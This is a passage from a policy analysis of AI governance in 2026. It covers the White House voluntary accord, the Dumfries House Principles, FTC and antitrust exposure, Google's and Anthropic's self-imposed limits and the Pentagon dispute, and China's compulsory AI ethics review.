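Finally, the accord does not specify what happens after a bad report. Investors can read a financial auditor's adverse opinion, and lenders may demand their money back because of it. A committee of the AI company's board will receive and evaluate the safety auditor's report, but it has no stated duty to publish the report, send it to the government or hold back a model. In the deterrence inequality, an audit raises *p*, the chance that somebody detects a breach, but leaves the fine *f* at zero. The audit therefore deters breaches only if directors take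 a bad report seriously or someone leaks it.

Each company must have its own minimum standards by the end of January, and the auditor may simply check whether the company meets them. Cofone (2026), in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, describes this as a growing pattern in which providers, rather than regulators, set the standards for judging their own systems. The most cautious company then runs the greatest risk of failing its audit, because it has promised the most. A common minimum would fix that, but the signatories would have to agree on it, which raises a legal difficulty.

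### The Dumfries House Principles

On 17 September 2026, twelve days before the White House meeting, King Charles III gathered people from the technology industry, government and civil society at Dumfries House in Scotland, the headquarters of his charity. He wanted them to consider whether they could jointly support a set of AI principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts private discussions of public policy, then ran further confidential talks and published ten principles on 4 December, the day of a reception at Buckingham Palace.

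The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) summarises the principles, which describe AI as an essential engine of human progress and hold that it should serve people and the environment. They call for "prudence at the frontier" and human accountability. They also state that AI can and should create opportunities in work and education, and that societies should share its benefits and burdens fairly. D'Cruz (2026), writing for Dumfries House in *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published*, adds that the principles recognise the importance of learning from the natural world and from the knowledge of different communities and cultures.

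People from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon were among those who contributed to the Dumfries House Principles. That is a wider group than signed the White House accord, but contributing commits a company to much less than signing does. The foundation's announcement quotes George Osborne of OpenAI, who welcomed the principles and said that developers must ensure "safety sets the pace of progress", but it doesn't list any companies that agreed to comply. The principles therefore lack the first requirement of an enforceable code, a party that owes the duty.

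The foundation states that the principles are meant to help people judge their choices and ask the right questions when AI presents new dilemmas, not to prescribe a regulatory system. Criticising them for having no penalties is therefore a little unfair. A fairer criticism is that they are too broad to help a developer choose. An executive can claim to have been prudent at the frontier after delaying a model for six months to test it, or after releasing it within a week if the tests went well and a less careful competitor was about to release something similar.

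The White House accord leaves much less room for interpretation. It is easy to check, for example, whether Nvidia has hired an external auditor by 31 December. But hiring an auditor could be only a very small step towards safety, and all six companies could meet every deadline and still release a model that breaks into other people's computers. A narrow pledge also makes it easier for signatories to neglect whatever it omits. The Dumfries House Principles cover jobs, education, fairness and the environment, none of which the four White House commitments address.

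The two documents bear on the argument over priorities. Six of the most powerful AI companies accepted dates and specific tasks to address the risk of models acting outside their control. The statements on work and fairness are general, with no date and no responsible party. This difference may reflect the hacking incidents more than any considered ranking, and an auditor's contract is also easier to write than a promise about employment. But a company could promise, for example, to give three months' notice before it replaces more than fifty employees with AI, to offer each of them a paid retraining place, and to publish how many found work within a year.

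Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, similarly thought that engineers still had to put the principles into practice. In his view, they must make clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, from design to decommissioning, test and monitor the system as it changes, and be equipped to intervene when something goes wrong. A professional body or regulator could turn these requirements into duties fairly quickly.

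### The case for self-policing and the case against

Supporters of the White House accord point first to its speed. The companies signed on the day of the meeting and must have auditors three months later, which is faster than legislatures usually move. Johnson told reporters that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the recommendations of an earlier House task force on AI, and that consensus in Congress had been hard to reach. If a law takes two years to pass, the models it was written for may no longer be in use when it takes effect.

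Trump's own defence was that the models are so complex that it is very hard for somebody from outside to get into them. He has a point, since the developers employ many of the people who understand frontier models best. But under the accord, external auditors examine the companies' controls, so the signatories evidently think outsiders can do useful work. If auditors can do that work when a company pays them, they could also do it for a regulator.

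The remaining argument is that the pledge is a step towards law. Zuckerberg called it a start, and the text says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Lawmakers can learn from voluntary practice which tests work before making any compulsory. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that usually distrusts regulation, has also responded fairly warmly. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the framework in many ways a positive step but warned that it leaves other questions about frontier AI governance unanswered.

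Critics doubt that the law will ever arrive. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* warns that treating voluntary measures as a permanent solution leads to "a decade of voluntary commitments" with no enforceable accountability. The history so far supports the warning. Companies meant their 2023 promises to last until regulation replaced them, but three years later the White House obtained new ones. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the companies' terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". According to Duball, Trump continues to oppose federal legislation and Congress remains at an impasse.

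Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, went further, telling NPR that only robust legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the harm to Americans, who bear the consequences of unsafe decisions. His point about the race is the hardest for the accord's defenders to answer. An auditor costs a large company very little, so all six can hire one and go on competing as before. Delaying a model could cost billions, and a company that delays alone may lose business to a rival.

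Four days after the first set of pledges was announced in July 2023, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, urged a US Senate subcommittee to go beyond the voluntary steps. He wanted the government to take systems off the market if they broke the rules, and a compulsory shutdown for any system that broke into other computers. The 2026 accord addresses nearly the same danger but does not require a shutdown.

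Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) takes a middle position, that the accord can work if backed by binding enforcement or federal oversight. This seems right, and the required law could be short. Congress could make appointing the auditor compulsory, give the auditor a right of access and require the company to report serious findings to a regulator within a fixed number of days. The same companies already face fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover in the European Union, according to Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026).

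### When a broken promise breaks the law

Even without such a statute, a signatory that breaks its pledge may violate existing law. The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it is likely to affect their choices. If an AI company advertised that an independent auditor had checked its safety controls when it had never hired one, the FTC would have a strong case, because the claim is specific, false and about safety.

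The vaguer a pledge is, the harder it is to enforce, as well as for outsiders to check. Courts and regulators treat boasts that nobody could measure, such as "the best pizza in town", as puffery, which is lawful. A company that claimed to follow the Dumfries House Principles by being prudent could probably defend the claim as puffery, but if it promised to hire an auditor by 31 December, a court could decide whether it had done so.

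Because the companies made their promise to the White House, the FTC would also have to show that it reached consumers and mattered to them. That would be easier if a company repeated the pledge in its advertising or terms of service. A company that intended to hire an auditor and later changed its mind might argue that its statement was true at the time.

The penalty for a first offence is usually light as well. In most deception cases the FTC can only obtain an order telling the company to stop, and can seek large civil penalties if the company violates that order. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking privacy promises to its users, and Facebook accepted an order, effective in 2012, that turned those promises into legal duties. It agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order in 2019, eight years after the accusation. State attorneys general can sometimes act faster. California's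 can seek up to $2,500 for each violation of the state's unfair competition law, and the total can be large if a court counts each misled customer as a violation.

A pledge could also matter if someone injured by an AI system sues its developer. To prove negligence, the victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which courts judge partly by what others in the industry do. If six leading companies have audited controls, a seventh without them will find it harder to argue that they are impractical. But industry custom doesn't settle the question. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for lacking working radios, although few tugboats carried them, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A signatory could therefore do everything in the accord and still be negligent. Duball reports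 that Anthropic told prospective investors it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", partly because it is unclear which laws apply to harm from chatbots.

### Why joint promises raise antitrust questions

Promises that competitors make together face stricter legal scrutiny. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and anyone whose business or property is harmed by such an agreement can sue for three times the damage. Courts almost automatically condemn agreements among competitors to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

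A good motive is not a defence in itself. The leading example is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), in which the Supreme Court considered a rule in an engineering society's code of ethics that stopped members from competing on price for a project. The society argued that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger and held that such an argument should be made to Congress.

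Developers who want to slow down together face a similar problem. On 18 September 2026, eleven days before the White House accord, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the AI business within SpaceX. They allege that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

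The subscribers have a difficult case to prove. Executives can make similar public statements without having agreed on anything, and since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to allege facts, beyond similar conduct, that make an agreement plausible. The subscribers must also show that they lost something, such as earlier access to a better model or a lower price. But if they could prove an agreement to delay new models, the companies would be in serious trouble, because delaying releases limits output.

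The Joint Commitment looks much safer. Hiring an auditor raises each company's costs slightly, and none of the four commitments fixes a price, delays a release or shuts out a competitor. The risk would grow if the signatories agreed on a standard that every model had to meet before entering the market. Smaller developers might then claim that the six had designed it to exclude them. Trump predicted that the companies would police each other, which could also cause difficulty if they swapped plans for unreleased models.

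His signature gives them little protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies that had bought up surplus gasoline to raise prices argued that federal officials had known about the purchases and approved them. The Supreme Court held that informal approval gave the companies no immunity, which they could get only through the procedure Congress had set.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said safety work need not wait for one. Both positions are reasonable because they fit different kinds of work. Companies can share a method for detecting a dangerous model with little legal risk, but an agreement to stop training larger models would be riskier. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question about a formal exemption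 opposed one, but they welcomed guidance from regulators.

Companies can already ask the Department of Justice whether it would challenge a proposed agreement, though a favourable answer doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing. The Defense Production Act goes further by giving companies a defence against antitrust claims when they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has supervised and approved for national defence. The government used this power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the Covid pandemic. A similar agreement on AI would need a public meeting, official approval and a record of what the companies did. These requirements would also make the companies' promises easier to check.

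Until then, American law gives developers odd incentives. A company that breaks its promise to hire an auditor will probably face bad publicity and perhaps an FTC order, while one that agrees with its rivals to delay a dangerous model, and does so, risks triple damages. A company that sets its own limit without consulting its rivals avoids that risk because it has made no agreement, but it may lose customers to a competitor that sets no limit.

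## Limits that AI companies set for themselves

A company that sets its own limits can usually remove them without anyone's permission. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons and withdrew the promise less than seven years later. Anthropic has kept two limits on military use at the risk of losing billions of dollars, but it has dropped a promise to pause development of dangerous models.

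### Google's weapons pledge

In early 2018 Google was helping the US Department of Defense analyse drone footage with AI, under a programme called Project Maven. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition in April asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the work, and that dozens resigned the next month. Google confirmed that it would not renew the contract. AP reported that Pichai published the AI Principles days later.

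Google's AI principles included a list of applications that the company would not pursue. *Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons* quotes the main items, including weapons, anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly help someone injure them, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". *Google introduces 'AI principles' that prohibit its use in weapons* (Coldewey, 2018) quotes Pichai calling the principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development".

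The wording of Google's pledge might still have allowed it to renew the Maven contract. Software that picks out vehicles in drone footage arguably has analysis as its principal purpose, even if an officer then uses the result to choose a target. Google decided to leave the project before it published the principles, so more of the credit for leaving belongs to the staff than to the principles.

On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the whole passage, titled "AI applications we will not pursue" (Love, Solon and Alba (2025), in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*). In the replacement, Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" in line with users' goals, social responsibility and international law (quoted in the Jersey Evening Post (2025)). Outsiders could once object to a contract simply because it was for a weapon, but Google can now accept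 such a contract and argue that its oversight is appropriate.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the revision in a blog post. They wrote that AI had "evolved rapidly" since 2018, that countries were competing for leadership in it, and that democracies should lead. The rapid change explains why Google might rewrite its principles, but not why it would drop the one on weapons, since more capable AI makes more capable weapons. The argument about competition is more serious, because if a hostile country builds AI weapons anyway, Google's refusal to build them weakens its own side without preventing those weapons.

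That argument is a much weaker reason for dropping the limit on surveillance, which ruled out only surveillance that violated international norms. Google didn't address the point, and Fortune (2025) notes that its blog post never mentioned the old promises. In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, accused Google of going back on its word. The promises were only morally binding, and Google faced no penalty.

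### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic wrote its limits on military use into contracts. American intelligence and defence agencies have used its model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what happened next, mostly from undisputed facts.

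Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than those for the public and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations. But they always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack people without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two.

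Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where one mistake could be grave. He also argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. For example, an agency could lawfully buy separate records of people's movements, purchases and web browsing, then use AI to combine them into profiles of millions of citizens.

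Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called the concerns understandable, but said the department had other suppliers who would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions. These threats were contradictory, since they implied that Claude was both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

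On 26 February Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred any company that did business with the military from doing business with Anthropic. Anthropic said that no "amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position. Yet on 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

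The department's best argument was that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how the military acts within the law. Michael also claimed that Anthropic had wanted to approve operations. He cited a December 2025 meeting at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a limit. Anthropic denied seeking any role in operational decisions and said its exceptions concerned only broad areas of use. If Michael's account is accurate, the limit had a serious practical flaw, because a commander under attack can't wait for a company to respond. But the department could have bought its AI elsewhere, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

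### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures within weeks and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, had given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and had misapplied the first statute. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it.

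The federal appeals court in Washington considered the second statute and reached the opposite result. It refused in April to suspend the designation, and on 25 September it ruled two to one for the government. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

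Anthropic could in principle make such a change before delivery, so its lack of access afterwards doesn't rule out the risk. Lin observed that the department tests each model before using it, and that the government's file contained no explanation of why those tests would be inadequate. The tests might well miss a behaviour that a developer had deliberately hidden, but that is true of every developer's models, and the department has to buy from one of them.

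Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to Reuters' *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

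The department moved away from Anthropic without waiting for the judges. Michael said in June that the move was about two-thirds complete, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* reports that the department planned to finish by 30 September. Even Lin's ruling allowed the department to make this move.

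Anthropic kept its limits but had little power to make its customer respect them. It could not see how the department used Claude or block a forbidden use, so it would probably have learned of a breach only from a whistleblower or a leak. It also could not control what other suppliers agreed to. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Amodei dismissed the safeguards reportedly included in that deal as "safety theater" in a staff memo that leaked, and he later apologised for the memo.

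### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the same month as Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic gave up a different limit. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, tied a model's safeguards to what it could do. For example, if a model could give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, the policy required specific protections against theft and misuse. Anthropic promised to pause training or hold back a release if it could not provide them in time.

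In version 3 of the policy, published in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what other developers do. It now separates the steps it will take alone from those it thinks the whole industry should take. It promises regular reports on the risks of its models and a public roadmap of safety goals. It would still consider delaying a model if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

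Anthropic's main reason was that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also found that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that governments had acted more slowly than it hoped.

The argument about rivals is reasonable, but a promise to pause matters most when rivals carry on, because a company gives up little by stopping when everyone else has stopped. The new condition is also easy to escape, since Anthropic judges for itself whether it is in the lead, and a leading company can nearly always point to a competitor close behind.

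The limits' different effects on Anthropic's business may explain why the company gave up its commitment to pause but stubbornly defended its two military limits. A pause could delay every new product Anthropic sells. The military limits excluded two uses of Claude, and the government had bought Claude with those limits in place for about two years.

### The two-company example

Google and Anthropic both gave competition as a reason for dropping a limit. A simple example from game theory shows why competition is such a strong reason. Suppose companies A and B each decide whether to keep a limit, and the table gives their profits, with A's first.

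| | B keeps the limit | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A drops it** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps the limit, A earns 4 by dropping it and 3 by keeping it. If B drops it, A earns 2 by dropping it and 1 by keeping it. A therefore does better by dropping the limit whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both drop it and earn 2 each, although each would have earned 3 if both had kept it.

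An outside penalty of more than 1 for dropping the limit reverses this. With a penalty of 1.5, A would get 2.5 instead of 4 by dropping the limit if B kept it, and 0.5 instead of 2 if B also dropped it. A would get 3 and 1 by keeping the limit, so keeping it is the better choice in both cases. The penalty must be larger if some breaches go undetected.

The government penalised Anthropic for keeping a limit. If a penalty like this lowers A's payoff for keeping its limit by 2, to 1 or −1, the penalty for dropping the limit would have to exceed 3 to have the same effect.

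Companies that compete for years might keep a limit without a penalty for breaking it. Suppose each of two companies keeps the limit until the other drops it, and then drops it for good. A company that drops the limit first earns 4 instead of 3 that year, but 2 instead of 3 in every later year. It does better to keep the limit if it values each year's profit at more than half the previous year's. But this only works if rivals can see a breach, and a company can hide a training run for months. A company that expects one breakthrough to decide the race will also care little about later years. If the two companies discussed such a plan, they could face the antitrust claims that threaten joint pledges.

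### When keeping a limit pays

The example also leaves out any reward for restraint. Claude reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps within days of the break with the Pentagon, which suggests that some people liked Anthropic's decision, or at least had just heard of Claude. Government lawyers pointed out in court that the company's valuation had risen, and Lin replied that the rise reflected her order suspending the penalties.

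Anthropic's business customers were more nervous. More than a hundred asked about the government's measures, and one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, a loss that a surge of free downloads would not offset.

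There is less evidence about staff. The Clearinghouse lists a brief supporting Anthropic from OpenAI and Google employees acting in a personal capacity. The brief suggests that some people at rival companies value such limits, but not that they would change jobs over them. Some Google staff did resign in 2018, but over a contract, as Google had not yet set a limit.

In the two-company example, the outcome depends on where the new customers come from. Suppose a company attracts customers worth 1.5 when it is the only one to keep the limit. If those customers all come from its rival, the rival's profit falls from 4 to 2.5, which is less than the 3 it would earn by keeping the limit too. The loss of customers has the same effect as an outside penalty, so both companies keep the limit.

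But if the customers are new to the market, the rival still earns 4, and the company keeping the limit earns 2.5, more than the 2 it would get by giving in. In the stable result, one company then keeps the limit and the other doesn't. This looks rather like the AI industry in 2026, and it does little to prevent the forbidden use, because the Pentagon needs only one willing supplier.

### Making reversal expensive

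A company that expects to be tempted to abandon its limits can make doing so harder. Contract terms do this to some extent. The department had to negotiate because it could not remove Anthropic's restrictions without the company's consent. But Anthropic could agree to remove them, and it did for most of them.

A company could make a stronger contract with someone who wants the limit to last. In 2018, for example, Google could have agreed to pay a human rights charity $1 billion if it removed the weapons passage within twenty years. The charity would have had every reason to collect, so Google would have faced a penalty from outside the company.

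A company's charter can also help a little. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit. This gives them legal cover to turn down a lucrative contract, but doesn't oblige them to. Only shareholders with a sufficient stake can sue over how the directors strike that balance, and shareholders can vote to change the charter. OpenAI's 2018 *Charter* is weaker still, because it is a statement of principles rather than a legal charter. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival that came close to building human-level AI first, but gave that rival no way to enforce the promise.

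Independent trustees have the advantage of not profiting when a company drops a limit. Anthropic has such a body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. *The Filing*, on the blog thesythesis.ai, describes up to five independent trustees who have growing rights over the board and can ask for outside review of the company's risk reports. However, under the design Anthropic published in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' agreement. The trust also existed when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. The board had to consult the trustees on changes to the scaling policy, but they had no veto.

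Anthropic's trust protects the company mainly from its own investors, and it offers no defence against a government that threatens to cut off the company's customers. Still, the blog's claim that the Pentagon captured Anthropic's mission before Wall Street could is too strong, because Anthropic kept both of its military limits.

Staff pressure is the only one of these devices that clearly ended a contract. Employees often learn of a project before the public does, and an AI company can't easily replace hundreds of skilled engineers at once. But the pressure fades as people leave and AI takes over more of their work. By 2025, the employees who had protested at Google had had almost seven years to leave. A company could make the pressure last through its employment contracts, for example by promising $1 million to any engineer who resigned within six months of its dropping a named limit. If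 a thousand engineers were eligible, the company would risk owing $1 billion and losing the people it needed to do the work.

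## China's compulsory ethics review

China now requires developers of some AI systems to submit their plans to an ethics committee, which can approve a project, require changes or refuse it. The riskiest projects also need the agreement of a panel of experts set up by the government. These developers therefore lack the freedom Google had to delete its weapons pledge, which nobody outside the company had a say in. Doctors have worked under similar committees since the 1960s, but China requires review at companies as well as universities and hospitals.

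### Which projects need a review

Ten government bodies issued the trial Measures for AI ethics review and services. The Chinese text, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）* (2026), is dated 20 March 2026, and the government released it in early April. The Measures impose legal duties and took effect on the day of issue, although Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) calls them a guideline.

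SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists the ten bodies in *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*. They include the ministries for industry, science, education and health, the central bank and the internet regulator. None is military, although a commission of the armed forces helped issue the general rules on ethics review in 2023, so it is unclear whether a military project like the ones Google once ruled out would need this review.

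Those general rules cover all of science and have applied since December 2023. They still govern whatever the 2026 Measures leave out, including how committees vote and which acts count as violations. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025) is an English version.

The 2026 Measures apply to AI research and development in China that may create ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. A program that sorts job applicants might well create such risks, though one that sorts parcels probably would not. Under the 2023 rules, the developer's project leader makes the first assessment of the risks and applies for review if the project seems to be covered.

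China's new rules probably require an ethics committee only from organisations whose research touches "sensitive" areas of ethics, because the relevant article refers back to the 2023 rules, which set that limit. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, which translates all 37 articles, says in its commentary that every university, research institution and company developing AI must have its own committee. An organisation without a suitable committee can send its project to a service centre, a specialist body that a ministry or provincial authority may set up.

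### A hospital system before the committee

Suppose a company in Chengdu with 60 employees wants to build an AI system for emergency departments. The system would assign beds and decide the order in which patients see a doctor, without waiting for staff to confirm.

The project's leader must first give the company's ethics committee a plan covering the system's algorithms, data sources, tests, funding and intended users. The leader must also assess the risks, explain how the company will monitor them and respond to emergencies, and sign a promise to follow ethical and research standards.

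The committee must have at least seven members, including specialists in AI, ethics and law, and people from outside the company. At least five must attend the meeting, and two-thirds of those present must support a decision. If only five attend, approval requires four votes, so two members voting against the project can block it. Outside advisers may speak but not vote.

Article 15 gives the committee six criteria, which might lead to questions like these:

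| Criterion | Question about the hospital system |
|---|---|
| Human well-being | Do shorter waits for the sickest patients justify the risk of ranking someone too low? |
| Fairness and justice | Did the training data include enough rural, elderly and very young patients? |
| Controllability and trustworthiness | Can a nurse overrule the ranking, and what happens if the system fails after a major accident? |
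| Transparency and explainability | Can staff see why one patient came ahead of another? |
| Accountability and traceability | Do the logs show which data and which version of the model produced each ranking? |
| Privacy protection | How does the company protect the medical records it uses? |

These are sensible questions, but Article 15 doesn't define what counts as a passing answer. Jiang Xiaojuan, a professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, raised this problem in November 2026 at the first conference of a new national society for the ethics of science, saying that ethical principles were hard to apply because they lacked concrete measures (Liu, 2026, *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理*).

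China's guidance on AI for medical imaging, published in August 2026, is more exact. It calls on developers to check that an algorithm's results hold across different devices, hospitals and groups of patients (Liu, 2026, *从原则倡导到精细指导，AI医学影像伦理治理迈出关键一步*). An inspector could ask to see those tests. But the guidance also calls for a "suitable" level of accuracy without giving a number. For the emergency system, the committee could set the number itself, for example by requiring the system to put at least 99 percent of patients who turn out to need resuscitation in the most urgent group, at every hospital and for every age band.

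The committee has 30 days to decide, or longer in complex cases. It can also request changes to the project. Geopolitechs translates this outcome as "approval after modification", but in the Chinese text the committee reviews the changed project again before the company can start work.

A company that disagrees with the committee's decision has three working days to appeal. If the appeal has good grounds, the committee must make a new decision within seven working days. This is a weak form of appeal because the same committee decides it. Patients have no right to appeal against an approval, though anyone may report a suspected violation to the company or the authorities.

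### The second review

Some projects must also go to outside experts. The official list has three entries:

- systems that join people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can mobilise public opinion or steer social attitudes
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings where safety or health is at risk

The hospital system belongs in the last group because it acts without confirmation and a mistake could kill someone. The list only triggers an extra review, unlike the European Union's risk classes, which determine a system's legal obligations.

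But the Measures don't define "highly autonomous". If a nurse had to click to confirm each ranking, the company could argue that the nurse was making the decision and that the project needed no expert review. With forty people in the waiting room, the nurse might click without looking. A better test would be how long staff have to check each ranking and how often they change one.

Once its own committee has approved the system, the Chengdu company applies to the provincial authority. Companies owned by the central government, and universities and hospitals that report directly to it, apply to a ministry instead. The expert panel must include at least five leading specialists in the field, as well as people who know ethics and law. Members may not judge projects that their own committees reviewed. The panel has 30 days to review the application, and two-thirds of all its members must agree.

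The experts check whether the company's committee followed the rules and assessed the risks reasonably. They can ask the developers to explain the project, but they rely largely on the same papers the committee reviewed, so a misleading risk assessment could deceive both. The committee then makes the final decision based on the experts' opinion.

After approving a project, the committee must normally check it at least every 12 months, or at least every six if it is a listed project, and can suspend or end the work. The project's leader must also report changes in risk between checks. For example, if the company retrained its system on records from a children's hospital, the committee might need to start its review again.

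In an emergency such as an epidemic, the committee would normally have 36 hours to review a listed project before sending it to the experts.

Article 26 creates a large exception. A listed project may skip the expert review if it already has to go through registration, filing or official approval, and those procedures check its ethics. The article gives the rules on synthetic media, recommendation algorithms and generative AI as examples. The ministry presents the exception as a way to spare companies extra paperwork (the industry ministry's science and technology department, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026)). Many of the chatbots and news feeds that can influence public opinion may qualify, so the panels could review relatively few of them. The article doesn't mention the hospital system, but its wording leaves room for other kinds of official approval.

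### Penalties borrowed from other laws

The 2026 Measures set no fines of their own but require authorities to punish violations under the laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. The 2023 rules list the main violations: forging documents to get an approval, starting work without one, going beyond what the committee approved, and obstructing a review. Committee members can also face punishment if they falsify papers or neglect their duties.

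The penalty therefore depends largely on what else the developer did wrong. If the Chengdu company seriously misused patients' records, the Personal Information Protection Law would allow a fine of up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover. If it handled the records properly but never applied for review, officials could use the law on scientific progress, which lets them order a developer to correct unethical work, confiscate unlawful gains and take back public money. In serious cases they can also publicise the violation and bar the developer from publicly funded research for a time. That ban would do serious harm to a university but might have little effect on a company with private investors.

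China's best-known ethics scandal shows the same dependence on other laws. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. A court in Shenzhen found that he and his colleagues had forged an ethics approval, and in 2019 it sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. But the conviction was for practising medicine illegally, and a company that forged an ethics approval for a chatbot would not be guilty of that.

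Officials also need to find the violations. An organisation must register its committee on a national platform within 30 days of creating it, register each listed project within 30 days of approval, and report on both by 31 March every year. These records help an inspector check whether the Chengdu company has kept to its plan, but they are much less useful against a company that never applied, because its project won't be on the platform. In the deterrence inequality, registration therefore raises *p* mainly for developers who have already obeyed the first rule.

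For the others, the authorities depend largely on complaints. The 2023 rules also make each organisation primarily responsible for investigating violations by its own people. If the organisation or its leaders are under suspicion, a higher authority takes over. The science ministry's separate misconduct rules, *科学技术活动违规行为调查处理规定* (2026), let officials investigate companies, individual scientists and the experts who assess their work.

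### The pilot cities

On 9 May 2026 the industry ministry announced a trial of AI ethics review. It chose provinces and similar regions that already had national pilot zones for the AI industry, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). Each could nominate one or two cities. From 1 June to 30 November the cities were to build up committees and service centres, review real projects and turn what they learned into technical standards, according to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*. The ministry would monitor progress monthly. On 26 August it said it was organising reviews in several cities (Jiang Huizi, *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查*, 2026).

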